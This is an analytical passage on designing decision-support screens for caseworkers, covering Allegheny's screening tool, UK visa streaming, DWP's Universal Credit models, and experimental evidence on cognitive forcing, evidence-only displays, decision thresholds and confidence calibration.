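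### Allegheny's score, notices and defaults

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines several of the seven forms. Call screeners use it for reports that mainly allege neglect, where the county can choose whether to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every report in the more serious category, so the score does not affect those decisions.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a process in which a screener reviews the allegation and the family's history, then runs the tool. The model scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score. If three children score 4, 6 and 18, the report counts as an 18, and she can't tell from the score which child it belongs to.

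What appears next depends on the score and on the children's ages. These were the rules in April 2024:

| Report | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18–20, with a child under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" notice, without a number | Investigate |
| Score of 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | A "low-risk protocol" notice, without a number | Do not investigate |
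| Any other | The number | None |

The county has changed the cut-offs over time. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a low-risk notice for reports with a score below 11 and no child under 12 in the family. The notice initially covered only 4% of reports.

Withholding the number at the top of the scale removes the difference between an 18 and a 20, so nobody can argue that a family is "only" an 18. But it makes the step from 17 to 18 very large. The screener sees a number and no default at a score of 17, but at 18, if the household has a young enough child, the number disappears and the software selects an investigation by default. If the only child is 17 years old, a household can score 19 and the screener will still see the number with no default.

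The defaults also favour investigation. A supervisor reviews every screening recommendation, but screeners need the supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk report and not to investigate a low-risk family. This makes it harder to dismiss a child in danger, but it also pushes mistakes towards unnecessary investigations, which intrude on families. The county had reason to worry about dismissing children in danger, because screeners had closed one in four of the highest-risk reports before it introduced the tool. They had also sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation.

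Supervisors do override the high-risk default. The county's review cites a 2018 study in which they overrode about a quarter of what were then called mandatory decisions to investigate. This shows that they used their discretion, but not whether they overrode the right cases. The county also reports that some screeners were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree, and a default is designed to add to that work.

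The default may account for much of the tool's influence. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it narrowed the racial gap in investigations mostly among high-risk reports, which are the ones likely to carry the default. They compared decisions before and after the tool arrived, though, and a high-risk report differs from the others in several ways at once: it has a notice, no number, a default and an approval step. The study can't separate their effects. (Vaithianathan also helped to develop the tool.)

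The county has said it wants to change the display again. One idea is to show several scores for different possible outcomes instead of one. That would make it clearer that the current score predicts removal from home, not harm in general, but it would also give screeners more numbers to reconcile in an office that makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. The county also plans to give screeners individual feedback on overrides that improved or weakened their decisions. This may help more than a redesigned scale.

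### Visa applications sorted by colour

The Home Office's streaming tool, which rated visa applications red, amber or green, had a simpler display than Allegheny's. Applications rated red received more scrutiny than those rated green. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged it in court over its use of nationality.

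The colour was especially poor for this purpose because it did not show the reason for the rating. An officer might investigate an application differently if she knew the concern was a doubtful bank letter rather than the applicant's passport, but a red marker looks the same in both cases.

Ratings like these can also produce the evidence that seems to justify them. Suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries do not qualify, and that the tool rates one country red and the other green. Officers check the red applications closely and catch 90% of those who don't qualify, but they catch only half in the green group. The refusal rates are then 9% and 5%, so the red country looks almost twice as risky even though the same share of applicants from each country don't qualify. If the agency uses refusals to set next year's ratings, the mistake will persist. This invented example leaves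 out any tendency of officers to refuse an applicant because her file is red.

Canada's immigration department began using an automated system to sort visitor visa applications in 2018, starting with online applications from China and India. The system picks out routine applications and can approve the applicant's eligibility automatically. An officer still checks whether there are grounds to keep the person out, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The department says the system never refuses applications or recommends refusal.

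With this design, a wrong automatic approval means that an officer may miss someone who didn't qualify. The direct effect of a wrong "not routine" is a longer wait and a human assessment, which is much milder than a red rating. However, an officer who knows how the sorting works can guess that a file sent for full assessment did not look routine, so the missing approval could act as a slight, unintended warning. This would disadvantage applicants from groups that the system rarely classifies as routine. An agency can check for this by comparing how officers treat similar applications that reached them by different routes.

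### Being selected is a recommendation too

Some systems select which cases a person will examine but make no recommendation about the decision. DWP is testing such a model for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. The model helps select claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether an existing claim is correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, described the model as a way to help officials prioritise cases. A spokesperson said a member of staff would always make the decision on a selected case. The department wants to keep some of the selection criteria confidential.

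The trial is a recent change. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use "algorithm driven risk scoring" to select these reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP uses automation to select people for the scheme. Both statements can be true, because software can select claims using fixed rules without calculating a risk score, though a claimant who gets a letter demanding documents won't notice the difference.

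Being selected for review affects claimants before anyone decides their case, because they have to find and send documents. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, pointed out that failing to respond was enough to trigger a referral on suspicion of fraud, and warned that many of the people affected are vulnerable. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through a review in the coming years.

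Given this background, one official answer looks narrower than it does at first. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That answer would be consistent with a model selecting a claim for review and a person referring the claimant after she doesn't reply.

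A reviewer may treat a claim's selection as a recommendation to find something wrong. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised the scheme, says that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. A reviewer who assumes that each claimant must have done something to be selected may keep asking a person with a correct claim for more papers. A notice in the file could give the true rate and explain what selection means.

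DWP has already written a notice of this kind for another scheme, in which banks flag accounts that may break benefit rules on savings or time abroad. Its press release *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", but opens with a warning to "benefits cheats". Staff who see both messages may well remember the warning, so the notice would be more useful on the screen where they see the flag.

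Claims that the model does not select are harder to supervise, because reviewers don't open them and so can't notice mistakes in them. DWP partly addresses this problem in its older model, which looks for fraud in requests for an advance on a first Universal Credit payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, the department adds a random control group to the requests that the model considers high-risk. Staff therefore examine some requests that the model would have let through, so DWP can estimate what the model misses. The Targeted Case Review trial needs a similar random group for the same reason.

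### Should later decision-makers see the output?

In Allegheny, staff see the score only during screening. The investigator who visits the family never sees it, nor does any caseworker who later works with the family. Both are based in regional offices and have little contact with the screeners, so they are less likely to hear the score in conversation.

The main argument for this rule is that a second look catches more mistakes if it is independent of the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system wrongly flags 100 claims and the first officer misses 40 of the mistakes. If a second officer judges those 40 claims afresh and also misses 40%, 16 wrong decisions remain. If seeing the flag and her colleague's agreement makes her miss 70%, 28 remain. Hiding the flag would prevent fewer than 12 wrong decisions in practice, because the same confusing document can mislead both officers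 even without a flag.

A second argument for hiding the score from investigators is that seeing it could change the outcomes that later versions of the model learn from. If a score of 20 made Allegheny's investigators more willing to seek a child's removal, the prediction would help cause the outcome that appears to confirm it. Hiding the score does not fully prevent this, because the score still influences which families investigators visit.

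With its advances model, DWP hides the output even from the first reviewer. The employee who approves or declines the request sees no risk rating, and nobody tells her that a model referred it. Her pile also includes random requests, partly to make it harder to guess which ones the model referred.

The arrangement makes DWP's performance figures more believable. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk, based on staff decisions. If staff had seen a "high risk" rating, it might have led them to decline those requests more often, making the model look more effective than it was.

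It may also have helped DWP find a fault in the model. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP found the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP could see the problem because staff had approved many of the requests that the model rated as risky. If reviewers had seen the rating and deferred to it, they would have declined more of those requests, and the model's referrals of older claimants would have seemed more accurate than they were. DWP has said that it will retrain the model.

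Hiding has its limits, though, and the first is that people can guess. If the random requests are a small share of the pile, a reviewer can assume that almost any request reached her because something looked suspicious. Let b be the share of random requests that staff decline and m the share of the pile that comes from the model. If the model's referrals are declined three times as often, the rate for the whole pile is

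m × 3b + (1 − m) × b = b × (1 + 2m).

If half the requests in the pile come from the model, a request there is twice as likely to end in refusal as a random one. If nine in ten do, it is 2.8 times as likely. DWP's record does not give the proportion. It describes every payment decision as human, but it also compares delays with requests that are "approved automatically", so staff may reasonably infer that a request on their screen has failed some check.

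The second limit is that staff can't question a recommendation they can't see. Allegheny's screeners could resist the miscalculated scores because they saw them. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model is involved can't report that it keeps sending her the same kind of harmless request, or explain to a claimant why the payment is late. An agency that hides the model from its own staff will also find it hard to tell claimants about it. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people should know when an automated tool plays some part in a decision about them, because they need that information to exercise their rights.

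The third objection is that a later worker may need the information behind the score. If a family's score is high partly because a new household member has a history of violence, the investigator should know about that history before she visits.

That objection is a stronger reason to pass on the facts than to pass on the score. The investigator can read about the violence in the records, and a benefits reviewer can look at the three transfers, without seeing a number that reduces them to a general suspicion. Agencies can therefore hide the score from people who are supposed to take a fresh look. They can still tell them that an automated system helped to select the case and give them a way to report odd selections. The score should stay in a log for auditors, and for the claimant if she challenges the decision.

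Unlike an investigator, an appeal officer may have to judge whether the decision was right and also how the first officer reached it, which requires knowing what that officer saw. She could assess the claim from the evidence before opening the log, so that a mistaken flag doesn't shape her view of the applicant's bank statements.

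## Should caseworkers decide before they see the recommendation?

Software could hold back its recommendation until the caseworker who first handles a claim has recorded her own judgment, much as an appeal officer forms her own view by reading the evidence before she opens the log. Withholding the recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, a design step that makes people think before they accept advice. In some experiments, cognitive forcing led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations. It can also lead them to ignore right ones, because people are reluctant to give up an answer they have already recorded.

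### Four orders of work

Suppose the invented applicant's claim is waiting, and a model has concluded that her three transfers are probably undeclared income. The caseworker could come across that conclusion in four ways:

| Order of work | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up front | The claim opens with "probable undeclared income" beside the bank statements. She reads both and decides. |
| Decide first | The claim opens without the recommendation. She reads the statements and records "income", "not income" or "unsure". The recommendation then appears, and she keeps or changes her answer. |
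| On request | The claim opens with a button that reveals the recommendation. She can decide without pressing it. |
| Evidence only | She picks an explanation to examine, such as wages or a loan. The screen lists what in the file supports it and what counts against it, but never shows which explanation the model rates as most likely. |

The studies described earlier used three of these orders. Caseworkers saw the recommendation up front in the food-benefit experiment, on request in the hospital-admissions trial, and after making their own decision in Douglas County. These studies also differed in their tools, tasks and staff, so comparing them can't show the effect of order alone. The experiments below keep the task the same and vary the order, but mostly with members of the public rather than caseworkers.

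### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice with the experiment in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave correct advice for 75% of the meals. Some designs showed the advice immediately, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then change their answer, clicked a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it.

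| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice up front | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did far better on the same meals. Forcing also did not change overall accuracy. The paper does not calculate accuracy for cases where the advice was right, but its averages imply that participants chose correctly in about 72% of those cases with advice up front and 67% with forcing, a loss that offset most of the gain on bad advice.

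The researchers found no significant difference between the three forcing designs. Their experiment therefore supports interrupting people, but gives an agency no particular reason to require a recorded judgment rather than a button or a short wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort, to see who benefited from forcing. With forcing, the upper half followed wrong advice 57% of the time instead of 77%. The lower half followed it 37% of the time instead of 50%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't.

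That warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak because the study tested each half separately and not the difference between them. In both halves, people found the right ingredient much more often despite bad advice: 29% of the time instead of 8% in the upper half, and 26% instead of 9% in the lower.

Participants overall rated the forcing designs as more complex, but did not trust or like them significantly less. The upper half did trust and like them less, while the lower half's ratings hardly changed. An agency that chose its design based on a staff survey might therefore drop the step because of complaints from the people it helped most.

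Professionals may behave differently, because they have their own ways of working. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

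For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, those who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, the decide-first group scored 90% and the up-front group 91%, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to confirm. The order also made little difference to how often radiologists accepted flags for critical findings, which need immediate care. They may have examined those closely whatever the screen showed.

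The AI alone scored 94%, and the radiologists who decided first made little use of it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 first judgments, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They were probably wrong to hold out so often. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement. In the end these radiologists differed from the AI on 11% of findings, and the AI was four percentage points more accurate, so it must have been right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. (The standard of truth was the majority view of ten or more other radiologists, which is itself open to argument on difficult images.)

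Later results are mixed. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), 130 online participants tried two famous puzzles that often prompt a quick wrong answer. People without help got 33% right, people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and people who had the chance to answer alone before consulting it got 67%. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

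One weakness of advice on request is that people may not ask for it. Participants in the study had to click a prompt to get help, and at least 15 of the 41 who could do so from the start never did. That group used only 26 prompts in total. The 39 people in the decide-first group used 52, perhaps because trying the puzzle had shown them it was harder than it looked.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on a task closer to casework, in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Caseworkers judging a family's risk or a claimant's honesty also can't look up the correct answer in a table, as they could with carbohydrates, so the gains from the meal experiment may not carry over to casework.

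### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. He objects that ordinary decision support gives people one answer and a justification for it, so they spend their effort judging that answer instead of comparing the possibilities. In evaluative AI, the system identifies plausible options, the person chooses which to explore, and the system provides evidence for and against each.

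Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale. Benefits agencies are hard to place because they make many decisions, which favors recommendations, but those decisions are often serious enough to justify evaluative AI.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of the idea using "weight of evidence". The weight of a fact x for an explanation h is

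log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)].

A positive weight supports the explanation and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, repeated equal transfers appear in 30% of claims with undeclared income and 10% of claims without. The ratio is 3, so the weight is about 1.1. The word "loan" appears beside the transfers in 5% of claims with undeclared income and 20% of those without, so its weight is about −1.4. The two weights add up to about −0.3, which is slightly against undeclared income if both explanations were equally likely at the start and the two facts are independent. An evidence-only screen would show the two facts and the direction of each, and leave the caseworker to weigh them.

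Le and colleagues tested this on 302 lay participants, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. When the model was wrong, people who saw its recommendation with its evidence agreed with it 74% of the time. A second group, who saw evidence about all three prices but no recommendation, chose the model's wrong answer 53% of the time, but their under-reliance was 24%, compared with 18% in the first group. A third group saw only the evidence about the model's answer, without being told the answer. They chose the model's wrong answers about as often as the second group, but their under-reliance was 41%, because they struggled to interpret the evidence without knowing which answer it was for.

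The model was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people agree with it less. The evidence-only screen avoids about 21 wrong answers in every 100 cases where the model is wrong, and loses about seven right ones in every 100 where it is right. If those rates stayed the same with a better model, the losses would outweigh the gains once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who avoided its wrong answer found the right one. Nava's chatbot was above that threshold, answering 85% of the food-benefit questions correctly.

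Hiding the recommendation doesn't remove the model's mistakes either, because the evidence comes from the same model. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, but the correct answer was high. In a follow-up experiment, every participant who saw that evidence chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found less favourable results with 375 lay participants in Germany, who estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could open the evidence for and against with two buttons, and 63% did so for all four people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the evaluative AI group had the worst average score and the group shown only a recommendation had the best.

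Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Kornowicz's model was right for 75% of the people in his sample, close to the break-even point calculated above. It was also not much better than unaided participants, which left little room for any design to improve their decisions. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. An agency that tries evidence-only screens should probably show caseworkers the evidence without making them click for it.

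### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Most of these experiments judge a design by accuracy or by how often people follow wrong advice. A recommendation can also change how much evidence a person requires before reaching a conclusion. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the person's ability to tell cases apart.

Let H be the hit rate, the share of claims with undeclared income that a caseworker correctly flags. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of claims without undeclared income that she flags by mistake. A function z converts each rate to a standard normal score, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 31% becomes about −0.5. Then

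d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well she distinguishes the two kinds of claim, and

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

measures her threshold. A lower c means that she needs less evidence to flag a claim. Here are two invented caseworkers with the same ability and different thresholds, each handling 1,000 claims:

| | Stricter caseworker | Looser caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 50% |
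| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c | 0 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy if 500 claims have undeclared income | 69% | 67% |
| People wrongly flagged | 155 | 250 |
| Accuracy if 100 claims have undeclared income | 69% | 53% |
| People wrongly flagged | 279 | 450 |

When half the claims have undeclared income, the two caseworkers are almost equally accurate, but the one who flags claims more readily wrongly flags 95 more people. When one claim in ten has it, she catches 15 more real cases but wrongly flags 171 more people, and the difference also shows in her accuracy. Evaluators who use a balanced test set can therefore miss a problem that would be obvious in an office where most claimants are honest.

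In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) measured whether recommendations move the threshold. Their 290 UK participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. They completed ten practice trials with feedback, then ten test trials without it. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore evidence but saw no recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

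The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but their thresholds (c) differed. Compared with the unaided group, c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, 0.21 lower with the exploration tool and 0.34 lower with an explanation. In the evidence-only group, it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. People who saw a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between practice and test.

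The lower threshold was not obviously worse here, although Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. The unaided group was very strict, with a c of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. Benk and Miller don't report hit or false-alarm rates, but if d′ had been 1, the largest shift would have raised the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 9%. With equal numbers of true and false themes, accuracy would have improved slightly. That is a good trade in a word puzzle, but an agency that accuses people of fraud might not want nearly twice as many false accusations.

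The case for evidence-only screens is also weaker than the paper suggests. The thresholds in the evidence-only and bare-recommendation groups were only 0.10 apart, and the published comparisons are with the unaided group, not between these two. The evidence-only group didn't differ significantly from the unaided group, but it may not differ significantly from the bare-recommendation group either.

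The paper's claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices needs similar care. The "experts" were lay participants who knew more about this kind of task, not professionals. Their knowledge improved sensitivity (d′) but did not predict decision threshold (c). This result fits the claim but does not directly test whether recommendations shifted knowledgeable people's thresholds as far as other people's.

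Caseworkers' threshold for evidence can shift without anyone intending it. If a tool only ever warns of undeclared income, staff might gradually come to accept weaker evidence of it, and the change might not show up in an average accuracy figure. To detect it, an agency would have to count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately.

### What each order costs

Recommendations up front were usually the quickest to use, but the differences varied from one task to another:

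| Order of work | Time | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Up front | 29 seconds a decision in Benk and Miller's experiment; 41 in Kornowicz's | Radiologists called the AI useful for 36% of images |
| Decide first | No clear increase among radiologists: a median of 139 seconds an image, against 152 up front | Radiologists called the AI useful for 17% of images |
| On request | A click and the time to read; up to the user | People may never ask |
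| Evidence only | 49 seconds in Benk and Miller's experiment; 52 in Kornowicz's; no difference in Le and colleagues' | No more mental effort reported in Kornowicz's experiment, but over a third of users did not open the evidence every time |

The radiologists' times varied so much that deciding first could have added a moderate amount of time without it showing in the comparison. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the group shown the AI's output up front may also have spent longer considering it. When radiologists in that group reported something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the decide-first group. If that pattern held in casework, recording a judgment first would discourage some of the conversations in which people catch mistakes.

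Deciding first also felt slow. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI had made them faster, the decide-first group averaged 2.5 and the up-front group 4.2. The gap between the groups' usefulness ratings grew from under ten percentage points for the first five images to about 30 for the last five. An agency that pilots the step for only an afternoon could easily miss this growing dissatisfaction.

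### Does a first judgment become an anchor or a formality?

Good evidence supports the objection that people cling to their first answer. Radiologists kept about 95% of the judgments that the AI contradicted, and Douglas County's teams mostly explained away scores that surprised them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more and accepted it more readily when it matched their own judgment. A caseworker who has recorded a wrong judgment may therefore feel more certain of it when the system makes the same mistake.

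The puzzle experiment suggests the opposite. Participants who decided first got 38% right on their own and 67% after they could consult ChatGPT, so many of them changed their minds. This is probably because people can recognise a puzzle's solution once they see it. Similarly, a caseworker can look up a rule about travel costs for a medical appointment. But she has no comparable way to check a risk score of 16, so she is more likely to keep her first answer.

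Anchoring on one's own answer does no harm when that answer is right. If advisers had decided first, they might have kept many of the correct answers that bad suggestions overturned on the easy food-benefit questions, but they might also have held on to wrong answers on the hard ones. Deciding first therefore suits work in which staff know something the system doesn't, or are usually right when they disagree with it.

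The fear that deciding first becomes a formality is harder to test in an experiment, because participants have no queue of claimants waiting. The radiologists' data contain a hint of it. They marked each finding as present or absent and estimated its likelihood on a slider that started at 0%, and about three-quarters of their estimates stayed there. Many of those zeros were sincere, since most findings were absent, but Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have bothered to move the slider.

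Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and lack of time push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. If asked to decide first, a caseworker under that pressure could record "unsure" every time and wait for the recommendation. Douglas County's teams already guessed scores for fun, so she might also learn to enter whatever she expects the system to recommend, to avoid a disagreement.

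How well deciding first works depends partly on details the agency controls. The field for the caseworker's first judgment should start empty. It should ask only about the point in dispute, such as whether the transfers are income, because long forms discourage revision. A radiologist who has to reopen 33 boxes to change her answers has good reason to leave them alone. The recommendation must also stay hidden until the caseworker answers, and a red flag in the queue would reveal it.

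It is uncertain whether any benefit lasts. Kornowicz's participants made four decisions, Benk and Miller's made 20, and the radiologists read 40 images in two sessions, so the experiments can't show what happens after weeks of use. Spatola writes that in his own research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people later missed even obvious errors, though his article gives no figures. That is a reason to withhold the answer at first, but it doesn't show that staff required to decide first would still take that step seriously after a few months.

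Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. An agency could start with cases where a mistake would be serious and staff have information the model lacks, and add a random sample of the rest. Even if the sample changed nobody's mind, it would help the agency measure reliance on the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that judgments recorded before and after the advice can be used to calculate how much people rely on it, provided that staff take the first answer seriously.

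## How should the screen show how sure the system is?

An agency that wants to interrupt caseworkers only where it is likely to help has to know which recommendations are unreliable. Many systems can give each recommendation a confidence score, which a caseworker could also use to decide how closely to check. The score helps her only if it is accurate for her agency's cases and her judgment is better than the system's when the score is low.

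### Risk, confidence and data quality

Screens often merge three quantities that call for different actions:

| Quantity | Question it answers | For the invented applicant | What the caseworker can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | How likely is the outcome? | 31% chance of undeclared income | Decide how closely to check the claim |
| Confidence | How likely is the system's answer to be right? | 69% for "no undeclared income" | Decide how much weight to give the answer |
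| Data quality | What did the estimate have to go on? | One bank statement out of three | Ask for the other two |

If the software has to turn the applicant's 31% risk of undeclared income into a yes-or-no answer, the answer is "no undeclared income", with 69% confidence. A claim with a 5% risk gets the same answer with 95% confidence. A caseworker who sees "95%" beside the words "undeclared income" can't tell whether the claimant almost certainly has it or almost certainly doesn't.

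Neither number shows how much evidence the model had. If the applicant sent one bank statement instead of three, the model might still produce 31%, because that is the usual rate among claims with similar gaps. It might also produce 31% for a complete file in which the evidence points both ways. The caseworker should ask for more statements in the first case and weigh the evidence in the second. A list of missing facts would show which case applies, and even a rule engine can produce one.

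### Checking that 80% means 80%

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of the recommendations marked 80%, about 80% should be correct. To check this, an analyst sorts past recommendations into bins by stated confidence and works out how many in each bin were right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the formula for expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the size of each bin:

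ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of recommendations in bin m and n is the total. An invented agency that checks 1,000 recommendations might find this:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points | 0.4 |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
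| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 671 | 67% | | 7.9 |

The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, is 7.9 points. The most worrying gap is the 15 points among recommendations marked 90%, because a busy caseworker has most reason to accept those without checking.

Developers can often correct such numbers afterwards. Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps a model's raw scores to the frequencies observed in held-back cases without reversing the order of any two scores. This cut the ECE from 8.9 points to 0.8 for a rain-forecasting model and from 6.4 to 0.6 for a loan model. Both models stayed about 80% accurate, because the method corrects the scores without adding information about the cases.

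A low ECE is not enough on its own. If 5% of claims have a problem, a model that gives every claim a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help caseworkers tell which claims are riskier. A model can also have a low overall ECE if it overstates the risk for self-employed claimants and understates it for employees, because the errors can cancel out. So the agency has to check calibration separately for its own offices, claim types and groups of claimants, and check again when the rules or the caseload change.

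### What a flag means

A flag usually appears without a number, so the caseworker has to guess how often flags are right. Suppose 50 claims in 1,000 have a problem, and the model catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Then 40 of its 135 flags are right, or about 30%.

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
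| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged claims have a problem, or about 30%. Yet the supplier could truthfully advertise that the model finds 80% of problems and is right about nearly 90% of claims. (A model that never flagged anything would be right about 95%.)

The label "high risk" would also be true of these 135 claims in a sense, because a flagged claim is about six times as likely to have a problem as the average claim. But a caseworker could easily take it to mean that the claim probably has a problem. If she refused every flagged claim, she would wrongly refuse 95 people to stop 40 claims that do have problems.

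A frequency statement would make the odds clear: "Of 100 claims with this flag, about 30 have undeclared income and 70 do not." Giving both numbers is probably wise. In the experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples with an AI's help. Some heard beforehand that the AI was 80% correct, some that it was 20% wrong, and some heard nothing. The two descriptions are equivalent, but the paper concludes that a warning about error makes people less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

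The 30% holds only where 5% of claims have a problem. If b is the share of claims with a problem, s the share of problems that the model catches and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are real is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

In this example s is 80% and f is 10%. The same model's flags would be right only about 7% of the time in an office where 1% of claims have a problem, and 67% of the time in one where 20% do. So if a supplier worked out the frequency statement from another city's claims, it could badly mislead staff even with no fault in the model.

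### Seven ways to display doubt

Software could show its uncertainty about the applicant in any of these ways:

| Display | Example | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "69% confident" | Falls when a low figure is accurate; rises when figures are inflated | Falls when a high figure is accurate; rises when figures are too modest |
| Band | "Medium confidence" | May rise for the weakest cases in a band | May rise for the strongest cases in a band |
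| Verbal phrase | "Possible undeclared income" | Falls with a clear expression of doubt | Can rise with the same expression |
| Range | "Risk between 20% and 45%" | May fall if the width exposes a shaky estimate | May rise if staff dismiss wide ranges |
| Frequency statement | "About 30 of 100 such flags are real" | Should fall if staff overestimate flags | May rise if staff conclude that flags are usually noise |
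| Missing-data warning | "Two of three statements missing" | Should fall where the gap matters | May rise if the warning appears on most files |
| No recommendation | "No recommendation: too little data" | Cannot occur in that case | Loses any right advice that the system withholds |

Researchers have tested percentages, phrases and withheld advice more directly than the other displays, so several entries are predictions. Even an accurate percentage may go unused, as mid-range scores did in Douglas County.

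Earlier research on ranges is mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work in which people made better decisions with an estimate and an interval than with an estimate alone. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even experts often misread numerical and visual displays of uncertainty. A missing-data warning is easier to understand, and it shows the caseworker what to do next, which a percentage can't do.

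### What confidence scores do to decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online participants to judge from census details whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of them learned how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

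Participants who did not see the model's confidence scores switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the scores switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. They were using the scores as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate.

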